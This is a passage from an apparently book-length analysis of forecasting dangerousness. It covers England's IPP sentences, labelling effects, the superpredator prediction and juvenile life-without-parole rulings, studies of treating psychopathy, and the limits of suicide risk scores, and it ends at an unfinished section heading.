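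A larger group has been released and then returned to prison. People released from an IPP sentence remain on licence, which means that probation officers supervise them and can recall them to prison. In June 2026 there were 1,415 recalled IPP prisoners, more than 60 percent of all IPP prisoners in custody. UNGRIPP, a campaign group led by prisoners' families, now puts the number at 1,403.

A person can be recalled to prison without committing a new crime. In *Prisoners*, the minister Richards (2026) said that probation officers must believe they can no longer manage the person safely and have evidence of behaviour similar to that around the original offence. Levitt described this as a higher threshold than other offenders face. But in the same debate, Baroness Fox described a mother who had recently handed in her own son after an anonymous complaint that led to no charges. Lord Blunkett,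 who introduced the sentence as home secretary, said that people often stay in prison after officials have set aside the allegation behind the recall.

Recalls are therefore a bad measure of whether the original forecast was right. A recall looks like a failed release, and a later parole panel will read about it in the prisoner's file, but it may only be a second forecast. Beyond the Vote (2026), which summarises parliamentary correspondence, reports that recalls fell from 619 in 2024 to 426 in 2025.

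The Victims and Prisoners Act 2024 cut from ten years to three the time people must wait after their first release before they can ask the Parole Board to end their licence. If the board refuses, the licence now ends automatically after two more years in the community without a recall. The number of people serving the sentence outside prison has since fallen by more than two-thirds, according to Beyond the Vote, but the change did not directly help those who had never been released.

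### Deaths and self-harm

Ninety-two people serving an IPP killed themselves in prison between 2005 and December 2025, according to *Prisoners* (Timpson, 2026). Another 44 did so on licence in the community between April 2019 and March 2025, and figures for earlier years are not available. UNGRIPP's count of suicides has reached 96.

These figures alone cannot establish how many deaths the sentence caused, since many of the prisoners were already mentally ill. Comparisons with other prisoners help somewhat. According to Prison Reform Trust figures from the 2010s, there were about 550 incidents of self-harm for every 1,000 IPP prisoners, compared with 324 for prisoners with fixed sentences. The IPP rate was also more than twice that of people serving life, who likewise have no guaranteed release date. But life prisoners tend to be older and know from the start that they face many years in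 prison, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of uncertainty. Baroness Hyde told the Lords that the Prisons and Probation Ombudsman, who investigates deaths in custody, had also identified the sentence as a contributory factor in suicides (Hansard, *Imprisonment for Public Protection Prisoners*, 2026).

### The argument over resentencing

In September 2022 the House of Commons Justice Committee called the IPP sentence "irredeemably flawed". It recommended that courts resentence everyone still serving one, and that a panel of experts work out how to do it. Judges would replace each IPP with the kind of sentence normally given for the crime, and most prisoners would already have served longer than that.

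Conservative and Labour governments both refused resentencing because it would free, in many cases without supervision, people whom the Parole Board had declined to release. Levitt said in July 2026 that no government would release people whom the board "has adjudged" to be a continuing risk to the public. She added that if they could not be managed safely, "they will be living next door to you".

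The Parole Board refuses release when it is not satisfied that confinement has become unnecessary, so a refusal does not establish that someone is dangerous. Some of the people it refuses are dangerous, and others are people about whom it cannot tell. Ministers accept much less certainty for other prisoners. Prisons released 12,892 people from fixed sentences in the first three months of 2026, most of them automatically, without anyone having to find that they were safe.

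A better argument for caution is that the people easiest to release have mostly gone, so those who remain are probably more dangerous on average than the original 8,711, or at least harder to settle outside. The low rate of violence after the Baxstrom releases is therefore not a reliable guide to how they would behave. But the board has reviewed many of these prisoners repeatedly without deciding to release them, and waiting may not produce better evidence.

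The Howard League, a penal reform charity, proposed a compromise that leaves the Parole Board in charge. The amendment in its briefing note, *IPP amendment Sentencing Bill 2025 HoL committee stage* (2025), would require the board to set a future release date for anyone past their tariff whom it could not release at once, and to specify what had to happen first to protect the public. The government replied, in Hansard's *IPP Sentences* (2025), that the board must still find each prisoner safe to release. In January 2026, Fox cited UNGRIPP's estimate that freeing everyone would take at least another 11 years at the current pace (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

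That July, United Nations experts called for an urgent review and resentencing, according to the Morning Star's *UN urges British government to ‘eradicate the stain’ of preventative detentions*. The government changed course on 30 August, when the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, promised to end IPP sentences before the next election. The Prime Minister's Office's *Prime Minister blocks hundreds more criminals from sentencing changes* (2026) calls it deeply unjust to keep holding people who have served their terms many times over while serious criminals convicted recently could get out early. Norris promised legislation and said he would work with Blunkett and a former Conservative lord chancellor, Robert Buckland.

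Neither Burnham nor Norris explained how they would reconcile this promise with the Parole Board's refusals. Shirley Debono, who founded a group for prisoners' relatives, welcomed the news but told the Law Gazette that prisoners needed a timescale because so many earlier hopes had been disappointed.

### Whether a conviction makes people reoffend

The IPP harmed people mainly by keeping them locked up. Labelling theory, in sociology, is the idea that an official label can make someone more likely to offend even if they stay free. A person with a criminal label may struggle to find work, lose law-abiding friends and come to think of themselves as a criminal.

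Florida provided an unusual opportunity to test it. Judges there could find someone guilty of a felony, put them on probation and withhold the formal conviction. These people kept their civil rights and could lawfully say that they had never been convicted of a felony. Others who committed similar crimes got both probation and a conviction. *The Labeling of Convicted Felons and Its Consequences for Recidivism* (Chiricos, Barrick and colleagues, 2007) compared 95,919 men and women from the two groups.

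People with the formal conviction were significantly more likely to be convicted of a new crime within two years, after the researchers allowed for differences in their offences, records and backgrounds. The gap was wider for women, white people and those who had reached 30 without a previous conviction. That pattern fits the theory, since a first conviction at 35 changes a person's standing more than a fourth conviction does.

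But judges had chosen whom to spare, and they may have picked people who would have done better anyway, based on remorse, a supportive family or a steady job that the records left out. Reconviction is also an imperfect measure, because a prosecutor may pursue a known felon more readily than someone with a clean record who commits the same act.

Mueller-Smith and Schnepel (2021), in *Diversion in the Criminal Justice System*, largely avoided the first problem by using two sudden changes in how often courts in Harris County, Texas, let first-time felony defendants avoid a conviction. Defendants just before and just after each change were similar, so the differences in their later lives probably came from the conviction. Avoiding a conviction cut reoffending by about half over ten years and raised employment by nearly 50 percent.

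A felony conviction therefore seems to cause real harm, at least to people who do not already have one. It is less clear how far this result extends to predictions of danger, because a conviction brings legal penalties and appears in employers' background checks, while a confidential risk score does neither. Robert McDaniel's score harmed him only after the police acted on it and his neighbours saw them.

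### The word "psychopath" in court

Labels also affect how other people judge the same facts. In 2005, John Edens and colleagues tested this by giving students a description of a capital murder case. Sixty percent of the students who read that the defendant was a psychopath supported a death sentence, compared with 30 percent of those who read that he was psychotic and 38 percent of those who read that he had no mental disorder.

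That dramatic result comes from one experiment. *The Psychopathic "Label" and Effects on Punishment Outcomes* (Berryessa and Wohlstetter, 2019) is a meta-analysis of experiments that varied whether a defendant was labeled psychopathic. Compared with no diagnosis, the label led people to see defendants as more dangerous and to punish them more severely. The effects were modest on average and weaker when the comparison was with another psychiatric diagnosis, so part of the effect seems to come from having any psychiatric label.

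A juror has some reason to see a psychopath as riskier than average, since a high score on the Psychopathy Checklist adds more points than any other item in the VRAG. But the word may also persuade the juror that the defendant is evil or deserves to die, which no risk score can show. Most of these studies used volunteers who read short summaries. Real jurors see the defendant for days and have to reach a verdict together, which could weaken the label's effect or strengthen it.

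### Rosenhan's hospital study

For decades, the most famous evidence about psychiatric labels was *On Being Sane in Insane Places* (1973), by the Stanford psychologist David Rosenhan. He reported that eight healthy people had gone to 12 hospitals and complained of hearing voices say "empty", "hollow" and "thud". Every hospital admitted them, nearly always with a diagnosis of schizophrenia. They then behaved normally, but doctors kept them for an average of 19 days and discharged most of them with schizophrenia "in remission". Rosenhan claimed that staff saw everything a labelled patient did, even taking notes, as a symptom.

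The psychiatrist Robert Spitzer objected in 1975 that the discharge diagnosis, schizophrenia in remission, suggested the opposite. Doctors rarely gave real patients that diagnosis, so they had apparently noticed that these patients were behaving normally.

The journalist Susannah Cahalan found worse problems with Rosenhan's study while researching *The Great Pretender* (2019). Rosenhan had been one of the patients, and his hospital records show that he told doctors much more than he admitted in print. He said he had put copper pots over his ears to block out the noise and spoke of suicidal thoughts, which gave a doctor good reason to admit him. Cahalan could identify only two other participants. One of them, Harry Lando, had found his hospital stay helpful, and Rosenhan had left him out of the published results. After years of searching, she found no trace of the other six and came to suspect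 that Rosenhan had invented some of them.

She could not prove that, but the study is no longer usable as evidence about how doctors treat a label. It remains part of the history of psychiatry because it did much to weaken public trust in diagnosis.

### How a label outlasts the evidence for it

An older experiment better supports part of Rosenhan's claim. In 1968 the psychologist Maurice Temerlin played clinicians a recorded interview with an actor who portrayed a healthy, contented man. Some first heard a respected colleague remark that the man looked neurotic but was really psychotic. Of the 25 psychiatrists who heard this remark, 15 diagnosed a psychosis and none called him healthy. Nobody in the comparison groups, which did not hear it, diagnosed a psychosis. The samples were small and the colleague's authority was unusually strong. But parole panels also read earlier experts' opinions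 before they meet the prisoner, and five reports that repeat one another can look like five independent opinions. New York's doctors had routinely renewed the Baxstrom patients' confinement in much the same way.

Officials can copy legal errors as well as psychological ones. In April 2006 a judge gave Niki Dean Haycock an IPP for offences that the law did not cover. Except for about three months on licence, he stayed in prison until August 2026. Rozenberg (2026) reports in *Flaw in the IPP system* that this was nearly 18 years longer than he could have expected to serve under a correct sentence. Officials treated him as dangerous for two decades, until a new legal team established that the sentence had been unlawful from the start.

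A label also lasts because it reverses the burden of proof. Before sentencing, a court has to find that a person is dangerous, although the 2003 presumption weakened that requirement. Afterwards, the prisoner has to satisfy the parole board that he is safe. With imperfect methods, many people can't be shown to be either dangerous or safe. In the first section's example with a base rate of 30 percent, the method clears 6,850 people, of whom 900, or 13 percent, go on to do the harm. A judge who required proof of danger would probably detain none of these people. On the same evidence, a parole board that required a risk below 10 percent would release none of them, even though 87 percent would do no harm.

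Prison also removes most ways to supply that proof. A prisoner cannot show that he can hold down a job, stay sober near a pub or walk away from an argument with a girlfriend. Open prisons, which allow day release, come closer to testing this, but Ludford complained that ministers reject many of the Parole Board's recommendations to move IPP prisoners there. She quoted a mother whose son had received a six-year sentence and served 18 years. The mother said that most IPP prisoners were too traumatised to complete what their plans required. Lord Carter, a crossbench peer, added that the psychological harm of the sentence worsens prisoners' risk assessments, which would mean that the label produces some of the evidence later used to justify it.

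The government has tried to break this cycle with specialist wings, advocates who prepare prisoners for parole, and quicker reviews. Lord Timpson, the prisons minister, told the Lords that the average Parole Board review for IPP prisoners had fallen from 18 months to 14.5. More than 5,000 people have left the never-released group since 2012, though some of them died in prison. The label is therefore not permanent for most people, but it is much harder to lose than to acquire.

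Officials gain little by removing the label because, as von Hirsch argued, they risk far more by freeing a killer than by confining a harmless person. In 2021, long after he had left government, Blunkett told the Lords "I got it wrong", according to the Law Gazette. Burnham's promise is an exception, though he made it when prisons were so full that he was already releasing other offenders early.

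Courts have begun to correct some of the sentences. The Criminal Cases Review Commission, which investigates possible miscarriages of justice, has been reviewing IPP cases, and 25 have reached the Court of Appeal in 2026 as a result, according to The Justice Gap's *25 IPPs referred to Court of Appeal this year*. Haycock could show that his sentence plainly broke a statute, but a prisoner has no such error to show a court if the judge applied the law correctly and only misjudged how dangerous he was.

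## Children sentenced as beyond reform

People serving an IPP could ask the Parole Board to accept that they had changed, but American courts sentenced about 2,800 children to life in prison without any such review. A famous forecast in the mid-1990s made such harsh sentences seem prudent.

In November 1995 John DiIulio, a political scientist at Princeton, warned in The Weekly Standard that tens of thousands of juvenile "super-predators" were on the way. His article, *The Coming of the Super-Predators*, described boys who would kill over a slight, felt no remorse and had no concept of the future. His argument started from a projection that there would be about 25 percent more boys aged 14 to 17 by 2005. A study of 10,000 boys born in 1945 who grew up in Philadelphia had found that 6 percent committed five or more crimes before they were 18 and accounted for about two-thirds of the group's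 violent crimes. The political scientist James Q. Wilson applied that 6 percent to the 500,000 extra teenage boys expected by 2000 and predicted at least 30,000 more "murderers, rapists, and muggers". DiIulio added that each generation of such boys had been about three times as dangerous as the last, because more of them grew up in "moral poverty", without adults to teach them right from wrong. In his 1996 City Journal essay, *My Black Crime Problem, and Ours*, he predicted 270,000 more young predators over two decades and wrote that as many as half could be black.

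The 6 percent figure could not support this. It counted boys with at least five offences of any kind. They committed most of the violence, but most of them may not have been violent. Meehl and Rosen had criticised psychologists for reversing probabilities in the same way. Murder was far rarer than 6 percent, which would be 6,000 per 100,000. *Juvenile Homicide Offenders* (Khachatryan and Heide, 2023) gives a murder rate of 19.3 per 100,000 for people aged 14 to 17 in 1993, the worst year.

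Extrapolating from population growth was also a mistake. The adolescent murder rate had tripled since 1984, and a rate does not rise just because there are more teenagers. Khachatryan and Heide attribute the rise to the spread of the drug trade and easy access to guns, both of which could recede. DiIulio attributed it to the boys' characters, which he thought would get worse with each generation.

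The teenage population grew as expected, but the predicted crime wave never came. Arrest rates for juvenile homicide had begun to fall in 1994, before the article came out. Juveniles made up 15 percent of people arrested for murder in 1995 and 7 percent in 2014. The criminologist Franklin Zimring said in *As Ex-Theorist on Young 'Superpredators,' Bush Aide Has Regrets* (Becker, 2001) that the prediction "wasn't just wrong, it was exactly the opposite".

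By then DiIulio was working in the White House and wished he had argued for prevention. "Thank God we were wrong," he told Becker, though he still defended his data and denied responsibility for sending teenagers to prison. He later joined other scholars in a Supreme Court brief, *Brief of Jeffrey Fagan* and others (2012), which found no evidence that ending life without parole for juveniles would increase violent crime. James Alan Fox, a criminologist who had made similar predictions, said in Retro Report's *Combating the Myth of the Superpredator* that he had been describing what might happen if the country did not react quickly. Although a warning can prevent what it predicts, the decline had already started when this one was made.

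It is hard to say how much the forecast changed the law. Between 1992 and 1997, 45 states made it easier to try juveniles as adults, and Human Rights Watch later blamed the superpredator theory. But some of these laws were older than the word "superpredator", and the real increase in killings had already given legislators a reason to pass them. The word certainly spread. The Marshall Project's *Superpredator* (2020) counted nearly 300 uses in 40 news outlets within five years. Steve Drizin, who defended teenagers in Chicago, said it had "a profound effect" on how judges and prosecutors saw his clients.

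### Permanent incorrigibility as a legal test

By 2012, 28 states and the federal government required life without parole for at least some juveniles convicted of murder in adult court. More than half of these jurisdictions did so through general sentencing laws that made no exception for age. The conviction determined the sentence, so the judge did not have to predict anything about the child.

The Supreme Court ended these automatic sentences in *Miller v. Alabama* (2012). The case concerned two boys who were 14 at the time of their crimes. Evan Miller beat a neighbour with a baseball bat and helped set fire to the man's trailer. Kuntrell Jackson went along on a robbery in which another boy shot a shop assistant. The Court had already abolished the death penalty for juveniles in 2005 and life without parole for juveniles who had not killed anyone in 2010. Justice Elena Kagan wrote that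 children are more impulsive than adults, less able to escape bad surroundings and more likely to change. A judge who sentenced a child to die in prison as a permanent danger would have to decide that the child was incorrigible, and her opinion held that "incorrigibility is inconsistent with youth".

The Court did not ban the sentence for murder, however. It expected judges to use it only for "the rare juvenile offender whose crime reflects irreparable corruption", and acknowledged how hard it was to recognise one. Of the two boys, Jackson went free in 2017, while an Alabama judge sentenced Miller to life without parole again in 2021.

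*Montgomery v. Louisiana* (2016) extended *Miller* to people already in prison. Henry Montgomery was 17 when he killed a sheriff's deputy in 1963, and 69 when the Court ruled in his favour. Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote that *Miller* barred life without parole for all juvenile offenders except those whose crimes reflected "permanent incorrigibility". A state could comply by letting the others apply for parole.

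In his dissent, Justice Antonin Scalia (2016) ridiculed the idea of asking whether a teenager had been incorrigible half a century earlier. He read *Miller* as setting a test of how the prisoner had seemed at sentencing, "not whether he has proven corrigible". By that test, a man could reform completely and still have been correctly sentenced as beyond reform. Parole hearings avoid this problem because the board can consider what the prisoner has become. Montgomery's parole board refused him twice before releasing him in 2021, when he was 75.

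Brett Jones stabbed his grandfather to death at 15. In *Jones v. Mississippi* (2021), his lawyers argued that a judge must find a young person permanently incorrigible before imposing life without parole. The Supreme Court disagreed, six to three. It required neither a separate finding nor an explanation implying one, as long as the judge could consider the defendant's youth and choose a lesser sentence.

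One of Justice Brett Kavanaugh's reasons was that even expert psychologists find it difficult to distinguish passing immaturity from irreparable corruption. This is a fair reason to distrust a formal finding, which could make a guess look like a fact. But if nobody can identify the rare child who deserves the sentence, the more natural conclusion is that judges should not impose it. Kavanaugh answered that incorrigibility had never been a condition of eligibility for the sentence, as sanity is for execution. Justice Sonia Sotomayor replied in dissent that *Montgomery* had made it one.

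Her dissent also showed how much the outcome depended on the standard a state set for its judges. Pennsylvania presumed that a child could change and made prosecutors prove the opposite beyond a reasonable doubt. Fewer than 2 percent of resentencings there ended in life without parole again. Mississippi required judges only to consider youth in a non-arbitrary way, and more than a quarter of resentencings there ended in life without parole. Louisiana had imposed life without parole on 57 percent of eligible young offenders since *Miller*. The figures cover somewhat different groups of cases, but it is hard to believe that so many more children in Louisiana were beyond reform.

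### An act within a period and a person who will never change

Researchers can check a forecast that someone will commit a violent crime within five years once the five years have passed. They can count the correct flags, compare them with the base rate and improve the method. A forecast that someone will never change has no end date. Twenty years of good conduct could disprove it, but no one could confirm it before the person died. The sentence, like other kinds of detention, also prevents researchers from seeing how the person would have behaved if free.

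A psychiatrist may correctly predict that a boy of 17 will be violent if released at 20, yet the same boy may be harmless at 50. Evidence that he is dangerous now is therefore not enough to show that he always will be. "Irreparable corruption" is also partly a moral judgment of someone's character. Researchers can use arrest records to test whether the danger lasts, but not whether that judgment is right.

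Some young offenders do keep offending as adults. *Life after life*, by Sbeglia, Simmons and colleagues, cites the psychologist Terrie Moffitt's theory that a small group, 5 to 10 percent of juveniles in the justice system, offend throughout their lives. It adds that few if any factors reliably identify them in advance. Suppose a court had a flag with a likelihood ratio of 4, as good as many adult risk tools. If 5 percent of juveniles were persistent offenders, about 17 percent of those flagged would be; if 10 percent were, about 31 percent of those flagged would be. The base rate may be higher among children who kill, but even at 20 percent, only half of those flagged would be persistent offenders.

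### Pennsylvania's released lifers

Pennsylvania had more of these prisoners than any other state, and about 325 of them came from Philadelphia. After *Montgomery*, the city's prosecutors offered most of them a new sentence with a chance of parole. Daftary-Kapur and Zottoli, in *Resentencing of Juvenile Lifers*, tracked the 174 whom the state had released by the end of 2019. Police had rearrested six (3.5 percent), and courts had dismissed four of those cases. The other two (1.1 percent of the group) were convicted, one of contempt and one of robbery. The remaining 168 had been free for an average of 21 months without any known contact with the police.

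That follow-up lasted less than two years, but later studies with longer follow-ups found similar results. Sbeglia and colleagues followed 287 people released across Pennsylvania, who had been out for an average of 4.8 years by October 2023. Fifteen (5.2 percent) faced new misdemeanour or felony charges. Six of the 15 were charged with offences against a person, mostly aggravated assault, and one of those six was charged with murder. In *Incarcerated as a child, reentering as an adult*, Huppert, Covan-Rodriguez and colleagues report a rate of 4.2 percent over five years for Philadelphia alone.

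Sbeglia and colleagues searched only Pennsylvania's public records, so they would have missed arrests elsewhere. But eight of the 15 cases were still open and may not have ended in convictions.

A more serious objection is that the released prisoners were selected. A court freed the Baxstrom patients as a group, but these prisoners had to get past prosecutors and a parole board, who could both consider their conduct in prison. Of the 537 people originally eligible in Pennsylvania, 250 were not in the released group, but 175 of those had not yet served their new minimum term. Only 11 had been refused parole, and another 13 were still in prison after passing their minimum. If all 24 had been released and had faced new charges, the rate would have risen from 5 percent to about 13 percent. Selection by the parole board therefore cannot explain most of the result, although the people still serving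 long minimum terms may include more dangerous ones.

### Released at 25 and released at 50

The people in the Pennsylvania study were 50 on average when they left prison and had served almost 33 years. Studies of children who killed and were released much younger have found far higher rates of reoffending. Khachatryan and Heide describe 13 such studies, most of which found that the majority reoffended. *Juvenile Homicide Offenders Look Back 35 Years Later* gives more detail on a group from Massachusetts.

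| Group | People released | Typical age at release | Follow-up | New offences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A southeastern state | 48 | Not reported | About 30 years from the crime | 88 percent rearrested, 63 percent for violence |
| Texas youth facilities | 221 | Not reported | 10 years | 58 percent rearrested |
| Massachusetts prisons | 22 | 29 | 8 years | 32 percent reconvicted, 18 percent for violence |
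| Pennsylvania lifers | 287 | 50 | 5 years | 5 percent charged, 2 percent for offences against a person |

These studies counted different things over different periods, and the longer follow-ups gave people more time to reoffend. The first group also included boys convicted of attempted murder or manslaughter. Even so, the gap is too large to ignore. Four of the 48 men from the southeastern state killed again. Those who had served six years or less were more likely to be arrested again for violence than those who had served at least seven.

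The Pennsylvania results therefore don't show that these prisoners would have been safe at 20 or 25, or that all the fears about them were foolish. Crime peaks in the late teens and then declines, so a defender of long sentences can reasonably say that prison kept these people away from the public during their most dangerous years.

That defence works for a long sentence but not for one without any prospect of release. Life with parole could also have held these people through their twenties and thirties. Life without parole adds the claim that they would still be too dangerous at 50 or 60, the age at which the Pennsylvania study tested them. Age was a good excuse for the doctors who had called the Baxstrom patients dangerous years earlier, but it does not excuse a prediction that someone will stay dangerous for life, because growing older is one of the main ways in which people change. Criminologists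 knew that offending declines with age long before DiIulio wrote. Predicting that a boy would never change meant predicting that he would be an exception to this very common pattern.

Most of the released lifers went to prison in the 1980s or earlier, before the generation DiIulio warned about. But all of them had been convicted of murder, and the idea of permanent danger seemed most plausible for offenders of that kind. As with the Texas prisoners who killed again after leaving death row, keeping everyone in prison might have saved the victim in the new murder case, but it would also have meant holding more than 280 people who faced no such charge.

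Age may not be the whole explanation. About 90 percent of the Philadelphia group had taken part in education, therapy or other programmes, although they had no prospect of release for most of their imprisonment. Sbeglia and colleagues could not separate the effects of these programmes from those of growing up.

### The claim that psychopaths are untreatable

Clinicians have long made a similar claim, that treatment cannot help psychopaths. In this research, the term usually means people with high scores on the Psychopathy Checklist. If the claim is true, a court has little reason to order treatment or to expect change. Separately, jurors may punish someone labeled a psychopath more harshly, whether or not treatment works.

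Much of the pessimism comes from a study of Oak Ridge, the maximum-security hospital in Ontario whose patients also supplied the data for the VRAG. From the 1960s the psychiatrist Elliott Barker ran a programme there in which patients largely treated one another, in group sessions that could total 80 hours a week. Staff gave some of them LSD and other drugs. They also shut small groups naked in a windowless room for days and fed them liquid food through straws in the wall.

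In 1992 Marnie Rice, Grant Harris and Catherine Cormier compared men who had spent at least two years in the programme with similar offenders who had mostly gone to prison. Over about ten years, 77 percent of the treated psychopaths were violent again, compared with 55 percent of the untreated psychopaths. Treatment seemed to help the other men. Of those treated, 22 percent were violent again, compared with 39 percent of those untreated. Many readers concluded that therapy makes psychopaths worse. The researchers suspected that psychopaths had learned in the sessions to read other people's feelings and used this skill to exploit people.

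The study cannot support a general conclusion about treatment. It did not randomly assign men to the programme, so the treated and untreated psychopaths may have differed in ways the matching missed. The researchers also scored psychopathy from old files. Most importantly, the programme was very different from ordinary therapy. Patients could not refuse it, staff punished those who resisted, and it did little about drinking, work or the attitudes that lead to crime. In 2020 an Ontario judge held Barker, another psychiatrist and the province liable for harm to former patients. The results are evidence against Oak Ridge's methods, but they only weakly support the idea that psychopaths are permanently dangerous, since 45 percent of the untreated psychopaths had no known violence in ten years.

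The Mendota Juvenile Treatment Center in Wisconsin opened in 1995, the year of DiIulio's article, for boys the state's juvenile prisons could not control. Isolating a violent boy tends to make him more defiant, so staff respond to aggression by spending more time with him. They also review his behaviour every day and adjust his privileges for the next day, which rewards him quickly for improving.

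Michael Caldwell and colleagues reported in 2006 on 141 boys with high scores on a youth version of the checklist. In the two years after release, the 85 who had received the usual treatment in juvenile prisons were more than twice as likely to be violent as the 56 treated at Mendota. In a broader comparison over about four and a half years, the 147 boys in the untreated group killed 16 people and the 101 treated boys killed nobody.

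These results are remarkable for boys who looked much like the supposed superpredators, but the boys were not randomly assigned to the groups being compared. Caldwell worked at Mendota, and the boys who stayed there may have been more willing to change. The researchers adjusted for recorded differences but could not account for anything the records left out. A randomised trial elsewhere would be much more convincing.

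The evidence for adults is thinner. Jennifer Skeem, John Monahan and Edward Mulvey used the MacArthur study to follow psychiatric patients with many psychopathic traits. Those who attended at least seven treatment sessions in ten weeks were about a third as likely to be violent in the next ten weeks as those who attended fewer. Those who attended more may have been easier to help, and the follow-up lasted only ten weeks.

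In a 2010 review, Randall Salekin and colleagues found that treatment had benefits in three of eight studies of adults and six of eight studies of young people. Ten years later, Rasmus Rosenberg Larsen and colleagues reviewed the research on the checklist and found no good evidence that high scorers cannot benefit from treatment. But nobody has shown that a particular therapy reliably makes adult psychopaths less violent. This is partly because many programmes turned psychopaths away after the Oak Ridge results, so researchers had few chances to test a better treatment.

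## Patients sorted by suicide scores and by predictions that treatment is hopeless

The belief that treatment could not help psychopaths kept many of them from getting it. Doctors in other fields also use forecasts to decide who gets care. They may offer a hospital bed or therapy to a patient with a high suicide score and send a patient with a low score home. They may also stop life-sustaining treatment if they predict that the patient will die regardless.

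A suicidal patient may go without help if a doctor wrongly judges them safe, whereas a dangerous defendant benefits when a judge makes the same mistake.

### Pokorny's count of false positives

The psychiatrist Alex Pokorny ran the classic test of suicide prediction at a veterans' hospital in Houston and published the results in 1983. As Nielssen, Wallace and Large recount in *Pokorny's complaint* (2017), he assessed 4,800 newly admitted men with a wide range of rating scales and classed 803 of them as high-risk. Over the next five years, 30 of the 803 died by suicide (3.7 percent), as did 37 of the other 3,997 (0.9 percent).

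Pokorny's method had some predictive value. It flagged 45 percent of the men who died by suicide and 16 percent of those who did not, a likelihood ratio of 2.7, within the usual range for the risk tools that courts use. But 773 of the 803 flags were wrong. Pokorny thought some missed deaths were inevitable, because patients hide their plans and their circumstances change. He would have accepted a test that missed half the suicides if it raised no false alarms. The tests he had would flag up to a quarter of all patients to find the 1 to 5 percent who would die by suicide, which he called "simply not feasible".

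Later studies that followed patients forward in time had the same problem. One team built a statistical model for 1,906 patients with mood disorders, 46 of whom died by suicide, and the model flagged none of the 46. A much larger study used detailed army records and machine learning to rank 53,769 psychiatric hospital stays by American soldiers according to suicide risk. The riskiest 5 percent of stays accounted for just over half of the suicides in the following year, far better than Pokorny's result, but only 1.3 percent of the stays in that group were followed by a suicide.

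### What machine learning added

In 2019 Bradley Belsher and colleagues reviewed suicide models from five countries. Most models had good overall accuracy (0.80 or higher), but in most of them no more than 1 percent of flags were correct, according to *Developing a risk prediction model for death at first suicide attempt*.

*Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* (Spittal, Guo and colleagues, 2025), the largest recent review, reached a similar conclusion after pooling 53 studies with 35 million records. In the studies that followed whole groups of patients, the models flagged 45 percent of those who died by suicide and 5 percent of those who did not. The likelihood ratio was about 10, well above that of the court tools. But only 0.7 percent of the patients died by suicide in a year, so the PPV was 6 percent. For self-harm that led to hospital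 treatment, which is more common, the PPV was 17 percent.

Case-control studies had made the models look better than this. In these studies, researchers choose people who harmed themselves and a comparison group who did not, often in equal numbers. When the numbers are equal, half the sample has the outcome, and the PPV is high simply because of how the researchers built the sample. The pooled AUC for self-harm was also higher in these studies, at 0.93 compared with 0.80 in the others. Spittal and colleagues judged only three of the 53 studies to have a low risk of bias.

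They also calculated how often a flag with a likelihood ratio of 10 would be right in different groups over one year.

| Prediction | Base rate | Flags that would be right |
|---|---|---|
| Suicide in the general population | 0.01 percent | 0.1 percent |
| Suicide after leaving a psychiatric hospital | 0.5 percent | 5 percent |
| Suicide after hospital treatment for self-harm | 2 percent | 17 percent |
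| Further self-harm after hospital treatment for self-harm | 16 percent | 66 percent |

The last row is less useful than it looks because a doctor deciding whether to send someone home needs to know about the next few days, not the next year. The base rate is much lower over a few days, so more of the flags are wrong. *Suicide risk assessment* gives a hypothetical calculation for patients who have just left hospital, in which a forecast for the next year produces about 77 false positives for every correct flag and a forecast for the next day produces at least 4,600. The calculation assumes that clinicians are no better at recognising immediate danger than distant danger. They may be better when a patient is in an obvious crisis, but they would have to be enormously better to make up the difference.

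### The deaths among patients scored low

The Houston scales missed 37 of 67 deaths, and the models in the 2025 review missed more than half. Asking patients directly about suicidal thoughts does not solve the problem either. *Association between suicidal ideation and suicide* combined 71 studies in which clinicians or researchers had recorded whether people had such thoughts. Of the 5,811 people who died by suicide, 3,729 had no suicidal thoughts on record. Another 125,034 people had suicidal thoughts on record but did not die by suicide.

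NHS England's *Staying safe from suicide* (2025), guidance for everyone who provides mental health care in England, reports that five people in contact with mental health services die by suicide every day in the UK. At the last contact, staff had assessed four of the five as at low or no risk. NHS England calls this the "low-risk paradox" and takes it as evidence that sorting patients by risk does not work.

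That conclusion also depends on how many patients staff rate as low-risk. If they rate 80 percent of patients as low-risk and 80 percent of the deaths are in that group, the ratings have no predictive value. If they rate 95 percent as low-risk and the share of deaths is the same, the other 5 percent of patients account for a fifth of the deaths, so their risk is four times the average. Most deaths can occur among people with low scores even when the scores are informative, because so many people have low scores.

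If a clinic reserves therapy for high-risk patients, it denies therapy to most of the people who will die by suicide, because they received low scores. Spittal and colleagues point out that cognitive behavioural therapy reduces repeated self-harm in patients who have not been sorted by risk, so a clinic does not need a score to justify offering it. They also worry that a low score can falsely reassure staff. The son of one parent who advised NHS England died the day after staff asked him "three crude questions from a checklist" and rated him low-risk.

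### England's rule against suicide scores

In September 2022 the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which writes clinical guidelines for England, advised clinicians to stop using suicide scores. The current text of its guideline NG225, *Self-harm* (2024), advises against using risk scales to predict suicide or further self-harm, or to decide who gets treatment or who can leave hospital. It also advises against sorting patients into low, medium and high risk for any of these purposes. It recommends that clinicians instead ask what the patient needs and how to keep the patient safe. It also recommends that mental health professionals write a "risk formulation", an account of the person's particular difficulties and strengths that leads to a care plan.

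The rule had little evidence behind it. NICE's *Evidence review for risk assessment and formulation* (2022) looked for studies that compared patients who had a risk assessment with patients who did not, and found none. The committee instead used two British studies of whether it matters which kind of staff member does the assessment, which found that it mostly did not. So the committee relied largely on its own experience, which was that services withheld some treatments from people who had harmed themselves unless they were considered high-risk. It accepted that scales can be useful alongside a clinical assessment but thought the harm outweighed the benefit. It also decided not to call for more research because it thought new evidence was unlikely to change practice.

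*Clinical guidelines on self-harm and suicide prevention* criticises NICE for drawing firm conclusions from little evidence. This is a fair complaint about the process, but NICE's rule against using scales to refuse treatment is easy to defend, because a scale that misses half the deaths is a poor reason to send someone away. The ban on using scales for prediction at all is harder to justify, since a scale could also help a doctor notice a patient who needs more attention.

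The 2025 guidance from NHS England repeats the NICE rules and calls the continued use of fixed risk categories "unacceptable". Staff still have to forecast risk to decide who needs urgent help, and the guidance suggests that they tell colleagues something like "I'm very concerned about their safety today". This is still a clinical judgement of risk, but it may be better than a label because it refers to a particular day and colleagues are less likely to mistake it for a permanent fact about the patient. The guidance applies only to suicide and says that staff need different methods for other risks, including the risk that a patient will hurt somebody else.

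### The defence of suicide prediction

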